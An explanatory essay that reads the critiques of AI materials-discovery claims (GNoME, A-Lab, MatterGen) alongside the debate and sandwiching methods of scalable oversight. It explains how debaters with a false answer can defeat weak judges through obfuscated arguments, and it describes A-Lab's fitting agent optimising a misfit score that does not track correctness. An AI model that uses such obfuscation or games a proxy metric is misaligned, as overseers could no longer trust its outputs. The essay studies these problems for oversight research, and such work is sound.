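# The AI Materials-Discovery Critiques Read as Debate and Sandwiching Experiments

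## What the AI systems were said to have discovered, and why outsiders could not check it

Inorganic materials are solids such as table salt, quartz or the oxide in a battery electrode. Most are crystals, in which a small arrangement of atoms, the unit cell, repeats in every direction. Chemists have long found new materials by mixing, heating and measuring, which is slow. Between 2023 and 2025, three research groups announced GNoME, A-Lab and MatterGen, AI systems meant to speed up the search. Other chemists objected that many of the announced materials were already known or had been misidentified.

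The dispute depended on measurements that few people outside crystallography can read. Journal referees, editors and journalists still had to form an opinion, and most of them could only weigh one expert's argument against another's. AI safety researchers study the same problem, because AI systems increasingly produce work that their human supervisors cannot check.

### Known crystals and computed ones

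The standard record of known inorganic crystals is the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), maintained by the German institute FIZ Karlsruhe. The institute's *About ICSD* calls it an "almost exhaustive" list of structures published since 1913, and its *ICSD News* put the total at 335,032 in April 2026. An entry needs a full set of atomic positions, either measured or carried over from a known structure type, so the database leaves out compounds that were made and reported without them. The total also includes tens of thousands of theoretical structures, which FIZ Karlsruhe began adding in 2017 and labels separately.

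The Materials Project, a public database run from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, holds roughly 200,000 computed structures, according to a 2025 news feature in Nature. The calculations use density functional theory (DFT), a way of approximating how electrons behave in a solid. DFT gives the energy of any proposed arrangement of atoms, and researchers use these energies to test whether a compound is stable. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The stable compounds form the "convex hull".

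This test applies only at absolute zero and compares a compound only with competitors that somebody has already computed, so a compound that passes can fail later if someone computes a more stable competitor. Passing also does not mean that anyone can make the compound.

### The three systems

Google DeepMind built GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a set of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy far faster than DFT can. Other software generates candidates, largely by altering known crystals; GNoME picks out the promising ones, DFT checks them, and the results go back into the training data. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable by comparison with earlier databases. Some 381,000 of these stayed on the hull when the new structures were also compared with each other. The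 paper called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), written for the company's website, described it as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that tries to make compounds predicted by computer calculations. Software trained on published recipes chooses the starting powders and the temperature, robot arms mix and heat the powders, and more software analyses the product and changes the recipe if the target compound makes up half of the product or less. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted in 17 days. A correction in January 2026 changed the claim to 36 out of 57.

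Microsoft's MatterGen starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step into a crystal, and users can steer it towards a property they want, such as stiffness or magnetism. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, reported that MatterGen's structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generative models. They also had one of MatterGen's designs made, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr2O6, and estimated that its stiffness was within 20% of the target.

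These claims are about different things. GNoME's 381,000 entries are calculations, which DeepMind offered as candidates for synthesis, though it also pointed to 736 that other laboratories had independently made. A-Lab's claim is about physical powders, that a particular compound makes up most of the sample. MatterGen's paper makes many claims about calculated materials and one about a synthesized sample.

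### How chemists identify a powder

To identify a powder, a chemist shines X-rays of a single wavelength on it. The atoms in a crystal lie in families of parallel planes, and each family reflects strongly only at an angle θ that satisfies Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength and d is the distance between planes. A detector moves around the sample and records the intensity at each angle. The resulting graph, a row of peaks, is called a powder X-ray diffraction (XRD) pattern. With X-rays from a copper source, which most laboratories use, the strongest peak of sodium chloride appears with the detector at 31.7° and that of potassium chloride at 28.3°. Potassium ions are larger than sodium ions, so the planes are further apart and the angle is smaller.

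Peak positions give the size and shape of the unit cell. Peak heights depend on which atoms sit where, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. An analyst can identify a pure, familiar compound from its pattern. But a robot's furnace often produces a mixture of compounds whose peaks overlap, and the analyst then has to work out several three-dimensional arrangements of atoms from one line on a graph.

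The standard tool for this is Rietveld refinement. The analyst proposes a model: these compounds, with these atoms in these positions. Software calculates the pattern the model would produce and adjusts its parameters, such as the cell sizes, the share of each compound and the shape of the background, so as to minimise

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ,observed − yᵢ,calculated)²

where yᵢ is the intensity at the i-th angle and the weight wᵢ is larger where the measurement is more precise. Dividing this sum by Σ wᵢ (yᵢ,observed)² and taking the square root gives a misfit in per cent, known as Rwp. Toby (2024), in *A simple solution to the Rietveld refinement recipe problem*, notes that the procedure typically needs an expert, because a correct result may depend on adding the parameters in the right order. Toby co-wrote GSAS-II, the refinement software that A-Lab uses. In A-Lab a neural network guesses which compounds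 are present, and a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, operates GSAS-II with the aim of making the misfit small.

A small misfit is weaker evidence than it looks. Rwp covers the whole graph, including the background between the peaks, and a strong background that the model fits well can hide errors in the peaks. In a simulated example, adding background lowered Rwp from 23% to 3.5% without changing the errors in the model. Extra parameters also reduce the misfit, whether or not they correspond to anything real. A correct model can also get worse on some of the standard scores when the measurement is longer and more precise, because the better data expose its small flaws. No threshold separates good fits from bad ones. Experienced analysts look at the plot, check for peaks that the model misses, and ask whether the proposed structure makes chemical sense.

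Even a fit that passes all of this can belong to the wrong structure. In *Ambiguous structure determination from powder data*, Schlesinger, Fitterer and colleagues (2022) found four different structures for one organic pigment, all chemically sensible and all fitting the same pattern. They had started with about 21 million random trial structures. Altomare (2022) writes in *Solving molecular compounds from powder diffraction data* that all four were good enough to publish, and that other methods, including nuclear magnetic resonance and energy calculations, were needed to determine which was correct. The pigment was an extreme case, poorly crystalline and with few sharp peaks, and Altomare still thinks powder results are reliable if someone inspects them critically. Oxides fresh from a furnace usually give cleaner patterns. With them, the more common problem is that a known compound, or a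 mixture of known compounds, would fit just as well and nobody tried it.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, the main critique of A-Lab, that a confirming fit is never enough to show that a material is new. A chemist who heats the elements X, Y and Z together hoping to make XYZ should first check whether XY, XZ, YZ, leftover starting material or some other known compound explains the pattern.

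### Order, disorder and a compound that is new only on paper

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same structure, a cubic grid of alternating metal and chloride ions. The two salts can also form a single crystal together, with the formula Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x can take any value from 0 to 1. As Leeman and colleagues explain, the grid in such a solid solution stays perfectly regular, but each metal position holds sodium or potassium at random. Crystallographers describe this compositional disorder by assigning each metal position a fraction of each element, such as half sodium and half potassium. The cell size changes almost in proportion to x, a relationship known as Vegard's law, so at x = 0.5 the strongest peak falls at about 30°, between those of the two pure salts.

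If the sodium and potassium instead alternated in layers, the overall composition would be the same, and a chemist might write it NaKCl₂. But the structure would repeat over a longer distance in one direction and have lower symmetry, which would produce extra diffraction peaks, including one near 15°. Anyone claiming to have made the ordered compound should be able to show those peaks.

The peaks that indicate ordering are sometimes too faint to see. Their height depends on how differently the two alternating elements scatter X-rays. A sodium ion has 10 electrons and a potassium ion has 18, a large enough difference for the peaks to show. Tin and antimony ions, in the charge states they have in many oxides, have 46 each. Ordered and random arrangements of these two ions look almost the same in XRD, so a good fit to the ordered model is not evidence of order.

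Each position in a DFT calculation must hold one whole atom, so the Materials Project lists every compound as ordered, as Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge. To put a disordered compound into such a database, researchers have to pick an ordered stand-in, and there is usually more than one. Zeni and colleagues, for example, calculated the stiffness of three ordered versions of disordered TaCr2O6.

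The stability calculation omits the effect of atomic disorder, which grows with temperature. If two elements share their positions half and half at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), or 38 meV per atom in an oxide with the rock-salt structure, where half of the atoms are metal. A-Lab's targets had to lie within 10 meV per atom of the convex hull, so the omitted term can be several times the allowed margin. Whether the disordered form is more stable depends on how much energy the ordered arrangement saves, which varies from compound to compound.

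So a "new" compound can be reported without anyone making a careless mistake. A program replaces some of the atoms in a known crystal with a similar element, which it can only place in a regular order. The resulting structure matches no recorded crystal, so it goes on a list of targets. A robot heats the ingredients, but the two elements mix at random, forming a solid solution that may have been in the literature for forty years. Its pattern resembles the target's, so the software reports a success.

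### What "new" can mean

Much of the later argument was about which test of novelty a compound had to pass. One test was absence from the ICSD. A-Lab's team took its targets from Materials Project entries marked "theoretical", meaning that the ICSD had no such structure. When the Materials Project introduced that tag, its matching did not yet cover ICSD entries with shared positions, so a compound known only in disordered form was marked "theoretical" by default. The team also removed any composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 articles. Leeman and colleagues point out that many known compounds, especially disordered ones, are not in the ICSD.

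GNoME's developers advanced a candidate produced by substitution only if its formula was missing from 2021 copies of the Materials Project and a similar database. This test handles solid solutions poorly, because it counts NaKCl₂ and Na₃KCl₄ as two new formulas although both belong to one familiar series. The weakness matters especially for GNoME because 232,477 of its 381,000 stable structures came from partial substitution, in which another element replaces some of the atoms of one kind. After the A-Lab dispute, Zeni and colleagues used a stricter test for MatterGen. They compared its output with a reference set that included 117,652 disordered ICSD structures, using software designed to match ordered structures with disordered ones.

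If a compound is absent from the training data, the system did not simply look up the answer, which is useful to know about a robot that devises its own recipes. But a chemist may still have made the compound before. In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that they had always meant novelty in the first sense: the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The revised article adds that, for many of the targets, there are earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions.

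Most readers probably took the word in its plain sense, that nobody had ever made the material or published it. Nothing in DeepMind's announcement, which credited A-Lab with "more than 41 new materials", suggested another meaning.

All these tests depend on what makes two materials different. Leeman and colleagues concede that this question has no single answer. Doped silicon has almost the same diffraction pattern as pure silicon but very different electrical behaviour, and chemists in different fields would disagree about whether a solid solution with x = 0.1 is a different material from one with x = 0.2. Leeman and colleagues demand only that, when order is the only difference between a claimed compound and a known one, whoever claims the compound must demonstrate the order. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful whether the product is ordered or partly disordered. That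 is defensible as a test of whether A-Lab can make what it aims at, but using it as a test of discovery would count the disputed compounds as discoveries.

### Judging without the skill

A published Rietveld plot shows the measurement as dots, the model as a line and the difference between them as a curve underneath. Most educated readers can see that the line misses a tall peak once somebody points it out, but they cannot tell whether the miss is serious or whether a known compound would have fitted equally well. They also cannot tell whether a line runs through every dot because the model is right or because it has too many parameters.

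Looking up the compound in a database is of limited help. Full access to the ICSD requires a licence, and the same composition can be listed as Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 in one database and Pb2SnSbO6.5 in another. A reader who finds the related disordered compound despite these obstacles still has to decide whether it is the same material, and experts disagree about that.

Other kinds of expertise are also of limited help. A machine-learning researcher can judge how DeepMind trained GNoME, and a DFT specialist can recompute an energy, but neither can use that skill to determine what is in A-Lab's crucible, so both are non-experts for this purpose.

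Outsiders have to rely on what the experts say. In Nature's feature, Robert Palgrave, a solid-state chemist at University College London who co-wrote the critique, said that A-Lab had ended up making known, disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, replied that it "made the compounds that it claimed it made". Both men know the field and were talking about the same samples. A reader who cannot refine a diffraction pattern must choose between them by the quality of their arguments, or else by their standing and tone.

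Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Debate and sandwiching are two proposed methods for it. Both put a non-expert in much the same position as an outsider reading the materials-discovery claims, and measure how often the non-expert gets the answer right.

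## How debate and sandwiching work, and who plays which part

Debate is a way of training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check for themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Sandwiching, which dates from 2021, tests such methods with people who lack a skill that the AI system has. The disputes over new materials resemble sandwiching before a paper comes out and debate afterwards.

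### The debate game

A debate has two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, and a human judge. Both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and training adjusts both systems to win more often. After training, users can skip the debate and take a system's opening answer, because it should be the one the system can best defend.

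The proposal depends on the assumption, stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system that gives a false answer will usually lose to one that points out the flaw, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. They regard the assumption as an empirical question whose answer could vary by subject and judge.

Their first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement is the best available reply to the one before, so the judge hears a single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places. The debate stops when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to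 Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob only had to beat her original answer. A debater may also argue that nobody can settle the question, and the judge should reward that if the argument holds up. That would often be the right answer to questions about how tin and antimony ions are ordered, which X-rays can barely detect.

Debate can also reduce a large claim to a single fact that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues show this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she puts four primes between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. She splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second figure. She puts one prime in the pair 13 and 14 and one in the pair 15 and 16. Bob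 challenges the last pair, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime or that 16 is. A judge who knows that 15 is 3 × 5 and that 16 is even can reject her total without counting any primes. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but whenever a total is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong too. Each round halves the range, so a range of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

An argument about a powder can narrow in the same way. Suppose an author claims to have made ordered NaKCl₂. A critic answers that the ordered crystal would produce an extra peak near 15° and that the published pattern has none. If the author agrees that the peak should be there, the judge only has to look at the graph. If the author replies that the peak is too faint to see, the argument moves on to how many electrons sodium and potassium ions have, which anyone can look up. The judge does not need to understand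 diffraction as long as the two sides disagree about only one step in the reasoning and that step is simple.

It is less clear whether people can do this. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has to rule on one inference in a proof thousands of pages long without knowing what most of the words mean, and they expect this to make readers uneasy. They also worry that a judge who already believes something false may keep believing it however good the reply is. They suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement, because if the last statement still changes it, the debate has not settled the question.

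### What an opponent adds in theory

The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The problems H can solve alone form the class P.

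Now let one AI system offer a piece of evidence x for H to check. The answer to the question is yes if

∃x H(q, x)

or in words, if some x exists that H accepts. These problems form the class NP. A large sudoku is a familiar example, since a solution is hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who can reply with a statement y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, again polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe that it is far larger. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A novice cannot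 tell whether a master's move was the best one, but can watch two masters play the game out and count the score.

The judge may not have to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step, the value written there and the two input values, which comes to about log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation of s steps, or 23 bits for a million steps.

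Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake about the final step, which is why Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy. The assumption about computing power has caused the most trouble.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting game, Bob can count the primes in each half himself and see which figure is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people about physics problems, and found that a debater with the wrong answer could often prevent this kind of check by building a long argument from steps that each looked plausible. The opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step had failed, and often the debater who had built the argument did not know either. The researchers called this an obfuscated argument.

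*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with another example about primes. Alice claims that a very long number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows only that at least one of her statements is false. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and for large enough primes no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and the judge will find that Alice was right about it.

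In this example Bob could at least explain the test to the judge. The physics debaters often had no explanation that simple. The judge saw a complicated argument that one debater thought must contain a mistake and the other thought did not. But an honest expert with a long, correct argument can face the same objection. The judge therefore cannot reject every argument that draws this objection, or accept every argument in which the opponent fails to find the flaw. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search completely, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it.

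They also pointed out that experts know many things they cannot prove to a layperson step by step. A crystallographer may distrust a fit because it resembles others that turned out to be wrong. That is a good reason for doubt, but it comes from years of looking at plots, and the crystallographer can't easily convey it in a debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with obfuscation by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she is right, she earns points, and a larger error earns her more. In the last round, the error is the gap between Bob's estimate and the judge's verdict on the claim. In earlier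 rounds, it is the gap between Bob's estimate for the claim and the value implied by his estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that one is false and still give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to find a large error in one of his probabilities. She will most likely pick a true claim, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims again in the next round, Bob will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she cannot find herself, and she loses when neither side can find it, whereas Bob lost in that case under the old rules.

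The new rules make it hard for honest provers to win. If a true conclusion depends on a hundred correct steps, Bob can doubt each step slightly and reject the conclusion without any of his estimates being far wrong. Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing each part with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε, so a small ρ means a robust argument.

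Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most do. To overturn that conclusion, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If that quarter is picked at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 necessary steps, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

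When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many rough human judgements all being exactly right. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose to a false answer on some of them. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

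Barnes praised the mathematics in Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but was not persuaded that the problem had gone away. Barnes noted that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was recognising the honest arguments among them, and delicate honest arguments still lose under the new rules.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same kinds of problem with a simpler game. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of her smaller claims by a weighted lottery and continue with that. For example, if Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her but most do not, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting her must be wrong or misdescribed. One random check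 then has at least a 25% chance of finding such a paper, and ten checks have about a 94% chance. If she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad one would overturn her majority, so Bob can object that the claim is too sensitive.

With several levels of smaller claims, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels, so the game needs many repetitions. In return, honesty is the best strategy on every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do much better.

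The same reasoning applies to lists of materials. The claim that A-Lab made at least half of its 58 targets is false only if 13 or more of the 41 reported successes were failures, so a critic who checked one at random would have at least a 32% chance of finding a failure. The claim that it made exactly 41 is false if even one was a failure, so a critic who shows that three were failures has refuted it but barely weakened the broader claim. If the critic picked those three because they looked suspicious, they are also weak evidence about the other 38. Random checks help only if the judge can tell whether a checked compound was a failure, which most readers could not do in the first place.

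### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) begins with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text about illness, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it did not reliably do so. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

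Sandwiching lets researchers practise supervising models on tasks where some people do know the right answer. They choose a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its skill is sandwiched between theirs. The less skilled group then tries to get the model to perform as well as it would if the more skilled group supervised it. Cotra suggested having people who cannot program supervise a model that writes code, people who know little physics supervise one that answers physics questions, or people who speak only English and have only a dictionary supervise one that translates into French.

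*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and do their best, but they lack some essential skill or knowledge. The model has most of the skill and knowledge the task requires but does not use it reliably, while the experts have all of it. The non-experts work with the model, changing their approach as often as they like, until they are convinced that its work is good. Until then, they may not ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written on the subject. The experts then score the results. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method and start again.

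The experts stay out until the end because the method is meant for a future in which AI systems outperform every expert. Expert help during the trial would make the method look more effective than it would be in that future, when no such help will be available. Having the experts score the results afterwards avoids this problem and reveals mistakes that the non-experts made confidently.

Experimenters often relax the design by using multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key, so they don't have to hire experts. Bowman and colleagues did this in their trial. They also excluded one participant from each group of five because that person had done better without help than the model had, and so was not a non-expert at the task.

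A sandwiching experiment can test debate or simply questioning the model. Bowman and colleagues think debate is well suited to these experiments because a model that has to defend a wrong answer will produce misleading arguments even if it is normally helpful, which makes the trial harder and more realistic.

### The roles in a materials dispute

Referees and editors first had to decide whether an AI system's results were good enough to publish. Crystallographers who had no part in that decision later examined the same results, much as experts do at the end of a sandwiching trial. After publication, critics and authors argued in front of editors, journalists and other readers, as two debaters do in front of a judge.

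| Role | In debate | In sandwiching | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | An AI system | An AI system | The AI system, through its authors | The same |
| Defends it | The same AI system | The AI system, if the non-experts question it | The authors, in the paper and in replies to referees | The authors, in replies and corrections |
| Attacks it | A second AI system | Nobody, unless the method provides an opponent | A referee, if one objects | Critics who choose to write |
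| Judges it | A person who knows less than the debaters | Non-experts | Referees and editors | Editors, journalists and other readers |
| Scores the judge | In experiments, whoever holds the answer key | Experts, at the end | Outside crystallographers, later | Nobody whom both sides accept |

Experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert, who may be defending the wrong answer. A referee who hears only from a paper's authors is also in this position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes anyone who has to accept or reject a single model's answer the same way. Judges have mostly done worse in consultancy than in debate. Peer review without a hostile referee is thus a sandwiching trial of consultancy, and a published critique turns it into a debate about the same evidence. The comparison is not clean, because most of the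 readers who judge the debate did not referee the paper.

Sandwiching also needs participants who are not experts. A referee who can refine a diffraction pattern is an expert, like the people Bowman and colleagues left out as participants. If an error gets past such a referee, the explanation must be something other than a lack of expertise, such as a lack of time.

### Where the comparison fails

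In the debate protocol, an opponent challenges every answer, whereas a materials claim is challenged only if someone with the right skills has the time and thinks the claim important enough. The well-known disputes therefore cannot show how often false claims go unnoticed. They can still show how judges respond to a critique, which is what debate experiments measure. But the sample is biased even for that purpose, because critics pick claims they expect to defeat. Readers who side with a good critique might not have resisted a bad one.

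In debate experiments, one debater usually has to argue for an answer the experimenters know is wrong. Nobody assigned the authors or the critics a false position in these disputes, which makes them closer to the original proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted both systems to be free to choose their answers, and even to agree. They assigned one debater to lie only in their experiments, partly because human debaters tend to be honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions a compromise used in some later experiments, in which one debater chooses a side and the other must oppose it. A-Lab's authors also chose their side, but nobody had to oppose them.

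People who believe what they say do not hide evidence on purpose, but this helps the judge less than one might expect. An unintentional software error among dozens of fitted parameters can be as hard to find as one planted deliberately.

People have to answer A-Lab's critics because the system cannot. Those people have careers to protect and may not know why the software chose one structure over another. Irving and colleagues nevertheless expected to learn a great deal from debates between people, especially when the debaters are experts who know more than the judge or have had more time. They point to courts, where expert witnesses address juries. But they also want opponents of equal strength, which is easy to arrange with two copies of one AI system and hard with two groups of chemists.

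The rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed also let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, so that nobody can later change the meaning of a word. A copy of the A-Lab team saved in 2023, before anyone had objected to the word "novel", could have explained what the team meant by it.

The software might also have lacked the skill to tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one. That would be a different kind of failure from the one sandwiching addresses, in which a model has the skill but does not use it reliably. The two failures look the same to a referee, and a good supervision method has to catch both.

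The rewards do not sum to zero either. Authors can keep their paper, funding and press coverage even if they lose the argument, and critics can gain little by winning it. The two sides can also settle on a wording that lets both claim success. Irving and colleagues rejected a version of the game that rewards both systems for honesty, because the systems could then agree on consistent lies. Authors and critics have opposed interests over a particular compound only while the claim about it stays the same, because then one side has to back down. In debate, a debater who changes answer loses. When Irving and colleagues ran an image-recognition game, liars won more often if they did not have to commit to one lie in advance. Authors of scientific papers can narrow a claim and say that they never meant anything broader.

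The lack of an answer key is the most serious of these problems. A sandwiching trial treats the experts' verdict as correct by design. In the A-Lab dispute the experts disagreed, and some of the crystallographers who found fault with what the referees had accepted were also critics in the debate that followed, so they were both debaters and graders of the referees' judgment. Part of the disagreement was about what "new" means, which no measurement can decide. In the 2020 physics debates, a separate person who did not see the arguments answered questions about what each problem meant, but nobody had that job in the materials disputes.

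There is a partial answer key for scoring readers. Publication records show whether a compound had already been reported. The 2026 correction can also serve as a key for the compounds that A-Lab's team withdrew, because authors have no reason to give up a result they can still defend. Readers who believed in those compounds were wrong by the team's own account. There is no such verdict on whether a partly disordered product should count as a success, so readers' answers to that question can't be scored.

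## A-Lab as a sandwiching trial: what the referees accepted and what crystallographers found

After every A-Lab experiment, two programs identified what had been made, which determined the next experiment. Researchers stepped in when the result looked bad. Nature's referees accepted the article reporting the results, but crystallographers outside the project later rejected nearly all of those results.

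### How A-Lab judged its own products

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the procedure in the original A-Lab article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The corrected version's title has "inorganic" in place of "novel". A robot arm put each powder into a diffractometer, which scanned it for eight minutes at angles from 10° to 100°. A neural network then predicted which compounds the powder contained.

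The researchers trained a separate copy of the network for each target to recognise the target and the crystals in the ICSD that share its elements. They used 200 simulated patterns of each crystal, which included distortions found in real measurements, such as strain and impurity peaks. The possible answers did not include known compounds missing from the ICSD.

A-Lab had no measured diffraction pattern for the target, so the researchers calculated one from its DFT structure. DFT tends to overestimate crystal volume, by 4.3% on average according to the supplementary information, which shifts a peak at 30° by about 0.4°. A correction learned from known structures reduced the average error to 1.8%, or a shift of just under 0.2°.

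The software named a compound by running the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and taking the most frequent answer. It used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. High agreement means the answer does not depend on a few connections, but all 100 runs can still make the same mistake if the right compound was missing from the training set.

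The second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. The developers rewarded it for lowering the misfit Rwp and penalised it for crashing the refinement software or taking many steps without improvement. They trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. When they tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, it recovered the correct proportions. A-Lab's targets were much more varied, covering 33 elements and 41 structural types.

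The reward did not favour chemically sensible answers, or known compounds over new ones that fitted equally well. Leeman and colleagues also point out that missing a peak completely may raise the misfit no more than getting the peak shapes slightly wrong. An analyst would worry much more about the missing peak, because it means the model lacks a compound or is wrong altogether.

A-Lab counted a recipe as a success if the refinement put the target at more than 50% of the powder by weight. This percentage is reliable only if the refinement's model includes every compound in the powder. Suppose a powder is 40% target, 30% a known impurity and 30% something the software has missed. The refinement divides the whole powder between the two compounds in its model, so the target's calculated share is 40/70, or 57%, and the recipe passes.

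If none of a target's first recipes (up to five) passed, another program proposed new ones, using A-Lab's earlier data on which powders react with each other. For one calcium iron phosphate, A-Lab tried six combinations of starting powders, stopping when the sixth, heated to 1,000 °C, gave a 75% yield.

A-Lab ran about six experiments per target and counted a target as made if any of its recipes passed, which makes false successes more likely. If the software wrongly passed 5% of failed experiments, and its errors were independent, it would report success for 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of the targets A-Lab never made. The errors were probably not independent, because the same software was comparing similar powders with the same model, so it would tend to be wrong about all six experiments or none.

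When the automated fit was poor, a researcher analysed the pattern by hand. If disorder seemed to be the reason, the researchers replaced the ordered model with one in which similar metals share positions. They chose the metals using the Hume-Rothery rules, rules of thumb for which elements can replace each other in a crystal. They still counted the target as made if the overall composition and crystal structure stayed the same.

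### What the referees accepted

The original article reported that 130 of A-Lab's 355 experiments, or 37%, produced their target. Over 17 days, at least one experiment worked for 41 of the 58 targets, which gave the headline success rate of 71%. The researchers then reheated or reground samples of eleven failed targets by hand and obtained two more, for a total of 43, or 74%. They put the rate at 78% if they left out three targets whose calculated stability they no longer trusted.

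The article called all 58 targets novel. A program had screened the Materials Project for stability and novelty, which left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 looked stable in air, and the researchers picked 58 whose ingredients they could easily get. Szymanski and colleagues conceded that their novelty checks were "not exhaustive" and that they had later found earlier reports of some targets. They believed 52 of the 58 were unreported.

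Nature received the manuscript on 16 May 2023 and accepted it on 10 October. It published the anonymous referees' reports with the article, but attempts to open the file failed, so this section does not cover what they asked about diffraction, disorder and novelty, or which answers satisfied them. What they were willing to accept has to be inferred from the article itself, and some of its caveats may be there because a referee asked for them.

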